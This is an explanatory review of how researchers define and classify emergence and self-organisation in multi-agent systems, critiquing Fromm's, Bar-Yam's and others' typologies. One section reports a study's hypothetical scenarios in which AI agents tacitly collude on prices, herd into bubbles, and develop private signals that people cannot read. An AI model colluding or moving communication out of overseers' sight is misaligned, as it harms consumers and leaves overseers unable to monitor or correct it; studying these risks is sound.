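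Unlike a test of surprise, this test can be applied by looking for such knowledge in the code, and its result does not change as people become familiar with the system. But the condition is strict because it rules out all such knowledge. A programmer who gives robots a pheromone rule because ants find food that way has used knowledge of the function, even if no line of code mentions a trail. The rubbish-collecting robot is harder to classify. Its final program may contain no description of the task, but artificial evolution needs a score to decide which programs to keep, and Ronald and Sipper note that engineers usually define this score in terms of the global behaviour. Whether the robot's function is emergent then depends on whether "coding" includes the process that produced the program.

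### A shorter description

Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, define emergence by what happens to an observer's description. Their observer has a set of detectors, which are devices that answer yes or no, and a set of tools for describing what the detectors pick up. The relative complexity of a system is the complexity of the active detectors plus that of the relations between them. When another detector becomes active, there is normally more to describe, so the complexity rises. Emergence occurs when it falls instead:

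C(system later, with the new detector) < C(system before, without it)

This can happen because the new detector makes some of the others redundant. Suppose a camera divides the ground into 256 squares, each with a detector that switches on if an ant is there. Specifying one square takes 8 bits, so listing the positions of twelve scattered ants takes 96. When the ants form a straight line, a line detector switches on, and the observer needs only the first square (8 bits), one of eight directions (3 bits) and a length of up to 16 squares (4 bits), a total of 15 bits.

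The detector also has to be counted, and Bonabeau and Dessalles suggest using its size. If specifying the line detector takes 200 bits, it starts to reduce the total with the third picture, since each picture saves 81 bits. If the detector weren't counted, an observer could make any arrangement look simple by adding a detector built specially for it.

Emergence can occur without any change in the system. For example, a city's fractal structure, with similar patterns at different scales, is visible in a satellite photograph but not to a pedestrian. Bonabeau and Dessalles also treat scientific models as detectors. When a comet leaves its predicted path, astronomers have to list its positions one by one until they find a better formula or another body that explains the deviation. The path then has a short description again, which also counts as emergence.

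Bonabeau and Dessalles conclude that emergence takes place entirely on the observer's side, and that nothing would emerge without human observers and their concepts. Dessalles and colleagues later added that even a measure such as entropy presupposes someone who can assess how probable each state is. Crutchfield, by contrast, aimed to define emergence without an outside observer. Bonabeau and Dessalles's conclusion goes further than their definition, because anyone given the same detectors and tools can calculate the two complexities and get the same answer, and they allow the observer to be a computer.

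A more serious problem is that the definition is too easily satisfied. If detectors form a hierarchy, with each level taking its input from the one below, emergence necessarily occurs whenever a higher detector switches on where only lower ones were active before. For example, recognising a word from its sounds would count as emergence.

### The whole minus the sum of the parts

People often explain emergence by saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. In 2003, Aleš Kubík formalized this by subtracting the sum of the parts from the whole. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) extended his method to agents that move, belong to different types, or enter and leave the system.

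The method treats each agent as a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. All the agents write on a shared tape, and each string of symbols on the tape, called a word, represents a state of the system. Running the agents together yields one set of words, L(whole). The other set, L(sum), comes from running each agent alone and superimposing the results in every possible order. Where they overlap, an agent's symbol covers the symbol for an empty cell. The emergent states are those that appear only when the agents interact:

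L(emergent) = L(whole) − L(sum)

For example, a corridor of four cells has a robot at each end. Robot *a* moves right by the rule "af becomes fa", where *f* is a free cell, and robot *b* moves left by the rule "fb becomes bf". Both move at the same time, and two robots cannot share a cell.

| Run | Words on the tape |
|---|---|
| *a* alone | afff, faff, ffaf, fffa |
| *b* alone | fffb, ffbf, fbff, bfff |
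| Both together | affb, fabf |

Superimposing the separate runs allows *a* and *b* to each be in any of the four cells. The result is twelve words with the robots in different cells and eight in which one robot covers the other. Both words from the joint run are among the twelve, so subtracting the superimposed words from the joint run's words leaves nothing. Yet in the joint run the robots are stuck face to face, and neither would be stuck if it were alone.

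Now suppose that each robot switches on a lamp when another robot blocks it, and that capital letters stand for robots with their lamps on. The joint run then produces a third word, fABf. A robot alone never switches on its lamp, so this word is missing from L(sum) and counts as emergent. The robots are still stuck in the same way, and only the record of their state has changed. Whether a word counts as emergent therefore depends on which attributes the modeller chooses to encode.

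Szabo and Teo tried the method on a version of Reynolds's flocking model with equal numbers of ducks and geese, in which each bird aligns with and stays close to only its own kind. Ducks fly up to two cells per step and geese up to three. In one run with ten birds on an 8 by 8 grid, the state at step 12 was the same as at step 4, so the run had only twelve different states. Of these twelve, only the starting state was in L(sum).

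Kubík would call this whole difference emergence, while Szabo and Teo treat it as a set of candidate states to search for emergent properties. They define flocking as at least five birds of one type flying together, each next to another of its type. Ten of the eleven candidate states met this definition. The subtraction can find candidates without advance knowledge of flocking, but identifying which of them show flocking requires a separate definition.

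Computing the sum quickly becomes impractical, as experiments on the same small grid show:

| Birds | States when the birds interact | States in the sum | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

Ten birds took about an hour. Much of this effort is wasted, because superimposing lone behaviours produces many combinations that could never occur.

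Szabo and Teo avoid computing the sum by estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the birds' responses to their neighbours have changed the state since the start. They count a state as emergent if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, they could handle 1,024 birds on a 128 by 128 grid. The program took about nine hours to classify 4,072 states and labelled 4,060 of them emergent.

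A label that fits more than 99% of states is not very informative, and changing the threshold can change the result completely. In a run with 64 birds on a smaller grid, 217 of the 220 states would count as emergent with a threshold of 0.2, but only three with a threshold of 0.4. The new method also tests for something different, since interaction may have changed a state a great deal even if lone birds could have produced the same state.

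Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, examine other substitutes, including one that measures interaction by each agent's distance to its nearest neighbour. This measure takes little computation, but it would give a high score to agents that are close together without interacting, such as strangers on a crowded station platform.

### Six definitions, four cases

We can compare the definitions by applying them to four cases. The first is the trail on the ant bridge. The second is the pressure of an ideal gas, whose molecules hit the walls of a container but do not affect one another. In the third, a computer gives each of six robots a timetable of positions in advance, so that they drive in a circle without sensing one another. The fourth is a software deadlock. Two programs each need files X and Y. One has locked X and is waiting for Y, while the other has locked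 Y and is waiting for X, so neither can continue.

The papers themselves discuss only some of these cases. The other verdicts follow from applying their stated conditions.

| Definition | Ant trail | Gas pressure | Centrally planned robots | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Wolf and Holvoet | Yes | No: no interaction | No: the planner represents the circle | Yes, though it is not robust |
| Ronald and colleagues | Only in a simulation that surprises the observer | Does not apply: no designer | No: no surprise | Only if it surprises the observer |
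| Steels (emergent functionality) | Yes | No: no function | No: explicit design | No: no useful function |
| Bonabeau and Dessalles | Yes | Yes, for an observer with a pressure gauge | Yes | Yes, for an observer who can detect circular waiting |
| Kubík; Szabo and Teo | Not if the record shows only the ants' positions | No | No | Only if the record shows that the programs are waiting |
| AgentLink group | Yes, for robots programmed only with the ants' local rule | Does not apply: no code | No: the code contains the plan | No: no useful function |

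Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, think that a pattern's origin matters. They imagine an observer who sees six objects moving in a circle. The objects could be parts of one rotating disc, separate objects carried round by the same outside force, robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they do not, or robots whose controllers an engineer designed specifically to keep a circle. They count the disc as no emergence, the passive objects as the lowest grade, and both kinds of interacting robots as a higher one. Bonabeau and Dessalles's definition is the only one that can accept all four cases, because it ignores how a pattern came about. A circle of robots is equally easy to describe whether or not someone planned it.

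They conclude that emergence is subjective, because an observer's judgment depends on what the observer knows or believes about the objects. Their example supports only the weaker claim that positions alone are not enough to classify the system. Their formal conditions also concern whether each object's movement really depends on the others. That is a fact about the system, so an observer who mistakes the disc for a group of robots has made an error.

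The requirement of interaction explains most of the verdicts on gas pressure. In an ideal gas, each molecule contributes to the pressure independently, so adding up the pressures each would exert alone in the container gives the same total. The ant trail depends on interaction, but Kubík's subtraction can miss this. An ant alone on a clean bridge may take either branch, so superimposing lone ants produces every possible sequence of choices, including one in which all the ants take A. If 100 ants chose independently, at least 80 would take the same branch only about once in a billion trials. With pheromone this is the usual outcome, but the subtraction depends only on whether a state is possible, not how likely it is. It works better for the birds because a lone bird never changes its velocity, so superimposing lone birds cannot produce most joint states.

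Whether a definition of emergence should require a function depends on the definition's purpose. Steels and the AgentLink group wanted to build useful systems, and a deadlock serves no function. Engineers who look for faults need a concept that includes harmful behaviour. Szabo and colleagues give as examples failures in load balancers, which distribute work among servers, and the Ethernet capture effect, in which one computer keeps control of a shared network connection while others wait.

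Researchers also disagree about central planning. Vega and Nowzari report that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm because the drones form a picture, whereas biologists object because of how the picture comes about. Planning in advance usually removes interaction as well, so it is hard to tell whether the planning or the lack of interaction matters. If the central computer tracks the six robots and makes the others wait whenever one falls behind, the robots follow a central plan, but each one's movement also depends on the others. Kubík's subtraction then yields emergent states, provided the record includes which robots are waiting. De Wolf and Holvoet would still not call the circle emergent, because the computer holds the plan.

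## What types of emergence do agent researchers distinguish?

In *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), the computer scientist Jochen Fromm proposed a typology for multi-agent systems that researchers still apply to groups of AI agents. He calls a property emergent if no basic element of the system has it, which is Bedau's nominal emergence. He sorts emergent properties by feedback, or how an effect influences its own causes. Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback counteracts it.

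### Fromm's seven types

Fromm distinguishes four main types of emergence and divides each of the first three into two subtypes. He also assigns each main type a degree of predictability and a pattern of roles, such as the explorers and transporters in an ant colony.

| Type | Feedback | Roles | Predictable? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia, intentional | None | Fixed | Yes | Clocks, steam engines, software |
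| Ib, unintentional | Only between parts on the same level | Fixed | Yes | Pressure, the slope of a sandpile, avalanches |
| IIa, stable weak | From group to members, negative | Flexible | In principle, but not in detail | Foraging ants, flocks, prices under supply and demand |
| IIb, unstable weak | From group to members, positive | Flexible | In principle, but not in detail | Fads, market bubbles, the victory of VHS |
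| IIIa, patterns | From group to members, positive and negative | Fluctuating | No, or chaotic | Zebra stripes, real stock markets, the Game of Life |
| IIIb, adaptive | Many loops in an evolving system | Old roles vanish and new ones appear | No | Evolutionary leaps after catastrophes, scientific revolutions |
| IV, strong | All of the above, plus feedback between evolving systems | A new world of roles | Not even in principle | Life, culture |

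In type Ia, a designer gives every part its job. The gears of a watch, for example, gain a fixed role when the watch is assembled. Such a machine is brittle, because a single defect can stop it if it has no spare parts. Type Ib covers unintended properties that depend on how the parts are related. One example is the slope of a sandpile, since a single grain has no slope. A group's average salary doesn't count, because each member has a salary. Parts may also set off their neighbours, as in a row of falling dominoes.

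Type II adds what Fromm calls top-down feedback, in which a pattern in the group influences the members that produce it. The influence can be direct, as when birds stay close to a flock, or can pass through the environment, as with pheromone. In type IIa, the feedback keeps the system in balance. For example, a high price reduces demand and attracts supply, which brings the price down. In type IIb, the feedback drives the system away from balance. For example, people bought VHS recorders because others had them, so a small early lead grew until VHS had the whole market.

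Type IIIa combines positive and negative feedback. In the standard model of animal coat patterns, a substance promotes the production of both itself and an inhibitor that spreads faster, so pigment builds up in one spot and is suppressed further away. Share prices can behave similarly over time, when investors first buy because the price is rising and later stop because the shares look expensive. In type IIIb, a barrier holds back an evolving system until a catastrophe lowers the barrier or the system finds a way through. Type IV requires a new code, such as the genetic code or human language, that starts a new form of evolution.

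### Do feedback, roles and predictability agree?

Fromm claims that the classes stay the same whether we sort by feedback, roles or predictability, but his own example of steam engines contradicts this. He lists them under type Ia. James Watt's engines had a governor, a pair of weights that swung outwards as the engine sped up and so reduced the supply of steam. Every part had a fixed role and the engine was predictable, yet its overall speed acted back on one of its parts. The engine therefore belongs in type I if we sort by roles or predictability, but in type IIa if we sort by feedback.

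A system without any feedback can also be hard to predict. Suppose that each of 20 agents in a chain receives a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part and passes on the rest. The roles are fixed and influence runs in only one direction. But an error of one millionth in the first number doubles at every step and ends up larger than the entire range, so someone who knows the first number to only six decimal places cannot usefully predict the last one.

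Negative feedback does not guarantee stability either. Suppose a charging area meant for 50 robots holds 60. The robots read the number on a shared display, and just enough of them leave or join to correct the error it shows. If the display is up to date, the number drops to 50 and stays there. If the display is one round late, the number cycles through 60, 60, 50, 40, 40 and 50 indefinitely. If the robots also overcorrect, the swings grow. Fromm mentions delays only at the end of his paper, as a possible source of further forms of type III.

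The Game of Life is the most awkward case because its type depends on the criterion and the pattern. Fromm puts it in type IIIa, treating births as positive feedback and deaths from isolation or overcrowding as negative. But each cell responds only to its eight neighbours, and he assigns feedback between parts on the same level to type Ib. The rule for a cell never changes, which also suggests type I. Predictability varies too: we can calculate a glider's position far in advance, but people had to run the R pentomino to find out what it would do. Fromm also uses a Turing machine built inside the Game of Life as a toy model of type IV.

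Flocks raise the same difficulty, since the birds in Reynolds's model respond only to nearby birds. Flocking is type Ib if we describe this as feedback between neighbours and type II if we describe it as feedback from the flock, and the choice between these descriptions is largely arbitrary.

An ant trail can fit three of Fromm's types. Fromm assigns foraging to type IIa because the trail restrains ants that would otherwise wander. When ants choose between two equal bridges, however, the trail amplifies an early lead, as happened with VHS, and this fits type IIb. Pheromone also evaporates, which limits the build-up, and a system with both amplifying and limiting feedback belongs in type IIIa. The name "unstable" for type IIb is misleading because a colony or market that has settled on one option may keep it for a long time.

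The predictability scale does not clearly separate type II from type III. On this scale, type II is predictable in principle, type III is not predictable, and type IV is not predictable in principle. If only type IV is unpredictable in principle, then type III must also be predictable in principle, and differs from type II only in how hard it is to predict.

In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, Fromm describes this kind of taxonomy as "crude and coarse", a place to start. He also writes that emergence is impossible without top-down feedback, which would exclude type I. The classification is most useful for asking what influences what in a particular system, and whether each feedback loop amplifies or dampens a change. The answers show how a disturbance is likely to spread, though the accuracy of a forecast also depends on delays and on the precision of the data.

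### Does a huge number of combinations make life irreducible?

Fromm defines type IV as structures whose properties cannot be reduced, even in principle, to the properties and laws of the basic parts. He insists that this involves no magic and breaks no law of physics. His main argument, taken from the physicist Paul Davies, rests on 10^120, roughly the number of bits the universe could have processed in its lifetime if all its matter had served as a computer.

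The number of possible forms of life exceeds that limit. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 93 amino acids has 20^93 possible sequences, or about 10^121. The number of possible texts exceeds it too, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^125 different strings of 25 words. Fromm concludes that low-level physical laws cannot determine what organisms and cultures do, because no calculation could get through all the combinations.

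The argument fails because a law does not have to list every case it applies to. The mean-field magnet with 1,000 spins has 2^1,000 arrangements, or about 10^301, yet a single line of algebra gives its magnetisation quite accurately. A chemist working out how one protein folds starts from that protein's sequence and can ignore all the others. The criterion would also put far too many systems in type IV. Fifty bytes of computer memory have 2^400 possible states, more than 10^120, so a pocket calculator would move from type Ia to type IV.

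There are too many possible proteins of that length for any computer to test them all or store a table of their properties. Evolution could not have produced them all either, so which proteins exist today depends heavily on history. Someone who knew the laws of physics but not that history could not deduce which species are alive today. That person would be missing low-level facts, so their failure does not show that those facts would be insufficient.

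Fromm's better argument is that the Turing machine in the Game of Life could run on entirely different hardware, and that the theory of computation is not part of the theory of the Game of Life. Biology and linguistics similarly need their own concepts. This shows that a higher-level description can be independent of any particular set of parts. But we can still derive the behaviour of a given machine by following its cells step by step.

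### A constraint that no part reveals

The physicist Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, sorts emergence by what an observer would have to look at in order to find a property. He distinguishes four types:

- **Type 0:** The property is missing from a description of the parts in isolation. A list of the atoms in an object does not say how they are arranged.
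- **Type 1, weak:** The property follows from the positions and interactions of the parts, though it may be hard to extract.
- **Type 2, strong:** The property is a constraint on the whole system that does not show in any smaller group of parts.
- **Type 3, also strong:** The property depends on the environment. A key's ability to open a door depends on the lock as well as on the key.

His main example of type 2 is a row of three bits in which the number of ones must be odd, so only 100, 010, 001 and 111 are allowed. We can see this constraint only by looking at all three bits. The two lights and the bell in the earlier example of synergy have the same structure, except that an even number of the three is always on.

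Bar-Yam measures this by how much information different numbers of bits share. No bit carries information that the other two lack, so the first amount is 0. Any two bits are independent until we know the third, and then each determines the other. That gives 1 bit for each of the three pairs, or 3 in total. But two bits are enough to describe the whole system, so the amounts must add up to 2, and the amount shared by all three must be −1. Negative values like this indicate type 2 emergence. In a row of ten bits with the same constraint, a running total of these amounts swings between −126 and +126, even though 9 bits describe the system completely.

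Bar-Yam's type 2 emergence is close to what later researchers measure as synergy. His social examples include a fixed budget, where one department can gain only if others lose, and a household where somebody has to take out the rubbish.

Bar-Yam says that a strongly emergent property cannot be found in the parts or their interactions, and that it arises as a constraint when the environment selects which states are allowed. But local interactions can also produce such a constraint. Suppose ten robots stand in a line. Each of the first nine picks red or blue at random and tells the next whether the number of reds so far is odd or even, and the last picks the colour that makes the total odd. Watching the colours of any nine robots would not reveal this constraint, but reading the robots' rules would. *Emergence in Dynamical Systems* (2013) similarly judges that the institute where Bar-Yam works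 deals with weak emergence but often gives the impression of something more.

### The engineers' scale and the meanings of "strong"

Engineers who combine independent systems into larger ones use a scale based on simulation. Mittal and Risco-Martín (2017), in *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems*, give a version that others developed from work by Mark Maier in 1998:

- **Simple:** Simplified models of the components predict the behaviour.
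- **Weak:** A simulation reproduces the behaviour reliably, but simpler models do not.
- **Strong:** The behaviour is consistent with what we know about the system, but simulations reproduce it only sometimes, and nobody can explain why.
- **Spooky:** The behaviour is inconsistent with the system's known properties, and even a model as complex as the real system cannot reproduce it.

A behaviour can move down this scale as engineers learn more. Suppose that delivery robots freeze in three of 100 simulated runs for no apparent reason, which is strong emergence. If an engineer then finds that the freeze happens when two robots each wait for the other to clear a doorway, she can reproduce it at will, and it becomes weak emergence. Mittal and Risco-Martín describe this change as the normal result of new knowledge. The scale therefore describes the state of the engineers' models more than the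 robots themselves, and it helps engineers decide where to test further. A program can never show spooky emergence, because an exact rerun will reproduce its behaviour.

Engineers differ even in how they label the lower types of emergence. Holt (2024), of the aircraft maker Boeing, uses the term weak emergence when an aeroplane is designed to do things that none of its parts can do. *Emergence*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, reports that Page calls controlled flight simple emergence. In Fromm's typology, controlled flight would be type Ia, intentional emergence.

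The word "strong" is more confusing, because its meanings have little in common. Fromm treats Chalmers's and Bedau's uses of "weak" and "strong" as the same, although they differ. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) still uses Chalmers's sense, but for a problem in quantum theory unrelated to consciousness. The agent researcher Jean-Pierre Müller calls emergence strong when the agents themselves observe the pattern and respond to it.

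| Source | Emergence is strong if | Example | Can a group of programs show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Truths about it cannot be deduced from low-level truths, even in principle | Consciousness | Not in its behaviour |
| Bar-Yam | A constraint applies to the whole and does not show in smaller groups of parts, or the property depends on the environment | Bits with an odd number of ones | Yes |
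| Müller | The agents perceive the pattern and react to it | Investors who follow a share index | Yes |
| Fromm | A new code starts a new form of evolution | Life, culture | Only as a toy model, so far |
| Mittal and Risco-Martín | Simulations reproduce it unreliably, and nobody knows why | An unexplained freeze among robots | Yes, until someone explains it |

Market prices illustrate how much these meanings differ. Fromm classifies the balance of supply and demand as stable weak emergence, while Bar-Yam lists it as strong emergence. A trader who watches the price also meets Müller's condition. The price is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because it could be deduced from a complete record of what every trader did. We therefore learn almost nothing from a claim that AI agents show "strong emergence" unless the author says which meaning applies.

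### Which types do researchers link to AI risk?

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call Fromm's typology standard and use it in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to look for harm that could arise from AI agents' effects on one another. In this exploratory study, they reviewed earlier work, constructed two scenarios and drew diagrams of who influences whom, but ran no simulations. They list 17 risks in seven categories, without estimating how likely each one is.

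The first scenario is an electricity network in which AI agents manage homes, trade power and balance the grid. Darius and colleagues describe four patterns:

1. **Herding (type IIb).** An optimistic forecast leads some trading agents to buy. The price rises, other agents follow the trend, and news of the rise attracts more buyers until the bubble bursts.
2. **Tacit collusion (type IIb).** One company's pricing agent tries a higher price and a competitor's agent matches it. Both learn that this pays, so prices rise without any agreement.
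3. **Chaotic markets (type III).** Trend-followers amplify price movements, contrarian agents dampen them, and manipulative agents send false signals to exploit the rest. Bubbles of different sizes keep forming and bursting.
4. **Private communication (types II and III).** Agents develop efficient signals that people cannot read. An attacker who learns the code can mislead the agents, and the failure may spread until the grid collapses. The researchers classify the collapse as a harmful form of type IIIb.

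Some evidence supports individual steps, but the complete chain from private signals to a blackout is hypothetical. For example, Darius and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI agents set prices for competing car-charging companies. Its index of tacit collusion ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which they interpret as moderate collusion.

In the second scenario, agents represent both welfare agencies and citizens. One agency's agent wrongly labels a citizen "high risk" because of her neighbourhood. Other agencies' agents adopt the label, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation, although all rely on similar data. Extra checks in that neighbourhood then uncover more violations, which seems to justify the label. Some citizens stop claiming benefits to avoid trouble, so need appears to have fallen. The researchers link the later stages to type III because several feedback loops interact.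 They base the scenario partly on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that was used only in poor districts. They know of no welfare system that runs on interacting agents yet.

They associate risk mainly with types IIb and III, and they think type IIa keeps a system stable. They set type I aside because it involves either deterministic machines or passive parts, and type IV because they see no example of it in multi-agent systems.

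Excluding type I is a mistake, at least for the power grid. When one line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail as well. Power lines are passive parts, and Fromm assigns this kind of chain reaction to type Ib. The first scenario could end in a blackout this way. Deterministic programs can also cause trouble, for example through a deadlock.

The study also changes Fromm's definitions. His type IIa has only negative feedback, but Darius and colleagues define it as a balance of positive and negative feedback, and assign systems with only one kind of feedback to type IIb. That would make a thermostat, which has only negative feedback, an unstable system. Later they follow Fromm and classify the contrarian traders' purely negative feedback as type IIa. They give a nuclear chain reaction as an example of type IIb, whereas Fromm mentions chain reactions under type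 Ib. They also call herding "unstable" emergence in the scenario, but list it among the risks that lead a system onto a stable, harmful path. The study's descriptions of the feedback loops are therefore more reliable than its labels for them.

### Types without degrees

*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026), a review of social simulation, uses Fromm's four main types to introduce the problem of finding causes in complex systems, and follows him in classifying the Game of Life as multiple emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, instead separates systems in which a designer assigns roles to language-model agents from open-ended ones in which nobody does. This is close to Fromm's distinction between fixed and changing roles, and it is easier to check than predictability because the roles are written in the prompts. The textbook also asks readers to examine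 critically whether terms such as "emergence" and "collective intelligence" apply to these systems.

None of the typologies so far measures how much emergence a system has, apart from Bar-Yam's calculation for type 2. In Riedl's guessing game, the agents corrected their guesses in response to the group's total. This is negative feedback from the group to its members, so all the groups belong to Fromm's type IIa, even though significant synergy between pairs of agents was more common with some prompts than with others. Riedl's scores show this difference but do not identify the feedback loop that a designer would have to change.

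*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that the division into weak and strong emergence also fails to show researchers whether an explanation is worth looking for. A weakly emergent phenomenon is supposed to be derivable in principle, but the label does not identify which derivations could succeed. The paper proposes three types based on whether the symmetry of the underlying laws blocks a derivation. That symmetry does not block a derivation of temperature, but it does block one of the direction of time, so the paper concludes that a century of attempts to derive time's direction were bound to fail.

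## Is emergence the same thing as self-organisation?

Emergence and self-organisation are different, although they often occur together. Emergence concerns how a whole relates to its parts, while self-organisation is a process in which a system gains and keeps structure without external control. An ant trail shows both, but some systems show only one. Whether a system organises itself depends on what we count as structure and what we count as external.

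### Ashby's argument against self-organising machines

The idea that order can arise without anyone arranging it is much older than the term "self-organising". In 1637, René Descartes imagined matter thrown into chaos and left to the laws of nature, which would shape it into planets, comets and stars. According to De Wolf and Holvoet, the term seems to have first appeared in a 1947 paper by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the way its next state depends on its present state and any outside inputs. A system organises itself if it, rather than something external, changes this dependence.

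In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), Ashby argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own organisation. Suppose a robot turns left at its first 100 collisions and right at all later ones. It seems to have changed its own organisation. But if we describe the robot only by its position and heading, nothing in that description explains the change, so the cause lies outside the system as we have described it. If we also include the robot's collision counter, a single unchanging rule covers both kinds of turn.

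Ashby concluded that a machine cannot organise itself, and only appears to when something coupled to it changes the machine's rule. We can call the combined system self-organising in a looser sense, because one part reorganises another. An agent that learns is self-organising in this looser sense too, because a fixed procedure updates its policy.

The argument is valid, but it mainly shows that no system can meet Ashby's strict definition. In an ant colony, the ants' choice rule stays the same while the pheromone on the ground changes. Later definitions therefore require growing structure in a system's states rather than a change in its laws.

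### Order from inside and from outside

*Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) contrasts two of the several lines of work behind the concept of self-organisation. In 1959, the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the theory of stigmergy to explain how termites coordinate their building. The order comes from the termites' own actions. In the 1970s, the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues studied matter that becomes ordered when energy flows through it. For example, a layer of fluid heated from below can form a regular network of hexagonal cells. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues consider this fundamentally different from the termites' case because the pressure to organise comes from outside the fluid.

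The heat drives the fluid but does not specify hexagons, so it is better to treat it as a supply of energy than as control. De Wolf and Holvoet need this distinction too, because they exclude outside "pressures" from self-organisation but require a self-organising system to be far from equilibrium. A system can stay far from equilibrium only if energy keeps arriving from outside.

### De Wolf and Holvoet's four conditions

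De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as a dynamical and adaptive process in which systems acquire and maintain structure themselves, without external control. They derive four conditions from the literature: more order, autonomy, adaptability and dynamics.

Order increases when a system confines itself to a smaller range of its possible states. The resulting structure can be spatial, temporal or functional. De Wolf and Holvoet add that a system can have too much or too little order to be useful.

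An autonomous system may receive data from outside, but not instructions. For example, a computer self-organises if it configures the necessary software itself when someone plugs in a new device, but not if the user has to install the software.

Adaptability means that the system maintains its organisation when circumstances change. Deneubourg's choice rule for ants on a bridge with two equal branches fails this condition, because its count of past crossings never decreases. Suppose 1,000 ants have crossed branch A and none has crossed branch B when the food moves to a place that only B leads to. With the published parameter values, the next ant has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of taking B. Real pheromone evaporates, which gives a colony some chance to abandon an old trail. De Wolf and Holvoet say that a system needs negative feedback to escape a pattern that positive feedback has built.

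The last condition, dynamics, requires continuing activity far from equilibrium. It excludes a magnet at a constant temperature, which stays magnetised without a supply of energy. But physicists have applied the term "self-organisation" to spontaneous symmetry breaking, so not everyone requires this condition. They have also disagreed about whether a smooth flow that becomes turbulent is organising itself. De Wolf and Holvoet report that this dispute was never resolved and that there is no way to resolve it.

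### Can each occur without the other?

De Wolf and Holvoet's main example of self-organisation without emergence is a team in which every agent has a model of the team's intended behaviour. Suppose ten robots each carry a drawing of a circle and negotiate who stands where. If one breaks down, the others close the gap. The robots organise themselves, but the circle is not emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, which requires that no part explicitly represent the global behaviour.

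This example works for the circle, but the arrangement of robots within it may still be new, because the drawing does not show which robot stands where. The circle is also nominally emergent in Bedau's sense, because one robot cannot form a circle. The example therefore separates self-organisation from emergence only for people who, like De Wolf and Holvoet, do not count a pattern as emergent if the parts represent it.

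It also depends on when control has to be absent, since somebody outside the team made the drawing. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues in the AgentLink group define self-organisation as a change of organisation without an explicit external command while the system is running, so instructions given beforehand count as design. They call self-organisation strong if there is no central control, and weak if something inside the system controls or plans it. A team that elects a leader, who then assigns the positions, is self-organising only in the weak sense. This distinction is unrelated to the one between weak and strong emergence.

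De Wolf and Holvoet's example of emergence without self-organisation is a gas in a steady state. Its molecules keep changing places, but the amount of structure stays the same, so the gas is not organising itself. They consider its volume emergent because it results from attraction and repulsion between the molecules. But a gas fills its container, so the walls largely determine its volume. Even an ideal gas, whose molecules do not attract or repel each other, has a volume.

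The magnet is a better example. At a constant temperature of 0.9, its magnetisation stays at 0.53. This value results from interactions between the spins, but the order no longer increases. Föllmer and Kirman's model provides an example with agents. A small ant colony concentrates on one of two paths, then switches to the other, and keeps switching indefinitely. The concentration arises because ants recruit one another, but in the long run the colony becomes no more ordered. Whether we call this self-organisation can depend on how long we watch, since over a short period we might see an even split become a lopsided one.

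The AgentLink group changed its position on this. In its 2005 report, the group said that emergence implies self-organisation, because some process has to produce and maintain the emergent phenomenon. In their 2006 overview, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues accept that each can occur without the other. The magnet supports the later view, at least if self-organisation requires a system to be far from equilibrium.

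### Is self-organisation a cause or an effect?

When emergence and self-organisation occur together, some authors treat self-organisation as the cause. They see the interactions between individuals as the self-organising process and the emergent pattern as its result. Others treat self-organisation as an effect, an emergent property at the macro level, because the individuals may move in a complicated and disorderly way while only the pattern becomes more ordered.

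These views are compatible if "self-organisation" means the interactions in one and the growth of order in the other. On the ant bridge, the interactions that cause the takeover are ants marking and following pheromone, and the growth of order is visible in the traffic as a whole.

De Wolf and Holvoet also quote a remark from Shalizi's doctoral thesis that self-organisation increases statistical complexity, while emergence generally reduces it. Statistical complexity is the number of bits we have to remember to predict a system's future. The two claims are compatible because the first compares one system at two times, while the second compares two descriptions of it at the same time.

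The earlier example of two robots, one strictly alternating and the other usually repeating its last choice, shows both self-organisation and emergence. Suppose that both robots began by choosing at random and developed these habits on their own. At first, their past choices did not help predict their future ones, so the statistical complexity was 0 bits. Once the habits had formed, it was 2 bits, and this increase reflects self-organisation. If we now record only the first robot, which counts as emergence by Shalizi's definition, the complexity falls to 1 bit.

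### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In *When Can We Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003), Carlos Gershenson and Francis Heylighen argue that whether a system is organising or disorganising itself depends on which states an observer distinguishes and where the observer draws the system's boundary. They conclude that self-organisation is a way of modelling systems, not a special class of systems.

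The choice of states can reverse the result. Suppose 100 robots start on the left side of a room, half showing a red light and half a blue one. Later, all of them show red, but half have moved to the right. We can measure disorder as our uncertainty about a robot picked at random:

| What we record | Uncertainty at the start | Uncertainty at the end | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | Increases |
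| Side of the room | 0 bits | 1 bit | Decreases |
| Both | 1 bit | 1 bit | Stays the same |

Whether a system is self-organised depends just as much on where we draw its boundary. If a person turned the robots' lights red by remote control, the robots did not organise their own colours, but the order still came from inside the system if we count that person as part of it. Ashby similarly enlarged the "self" to include whatever changed the machine's rule.

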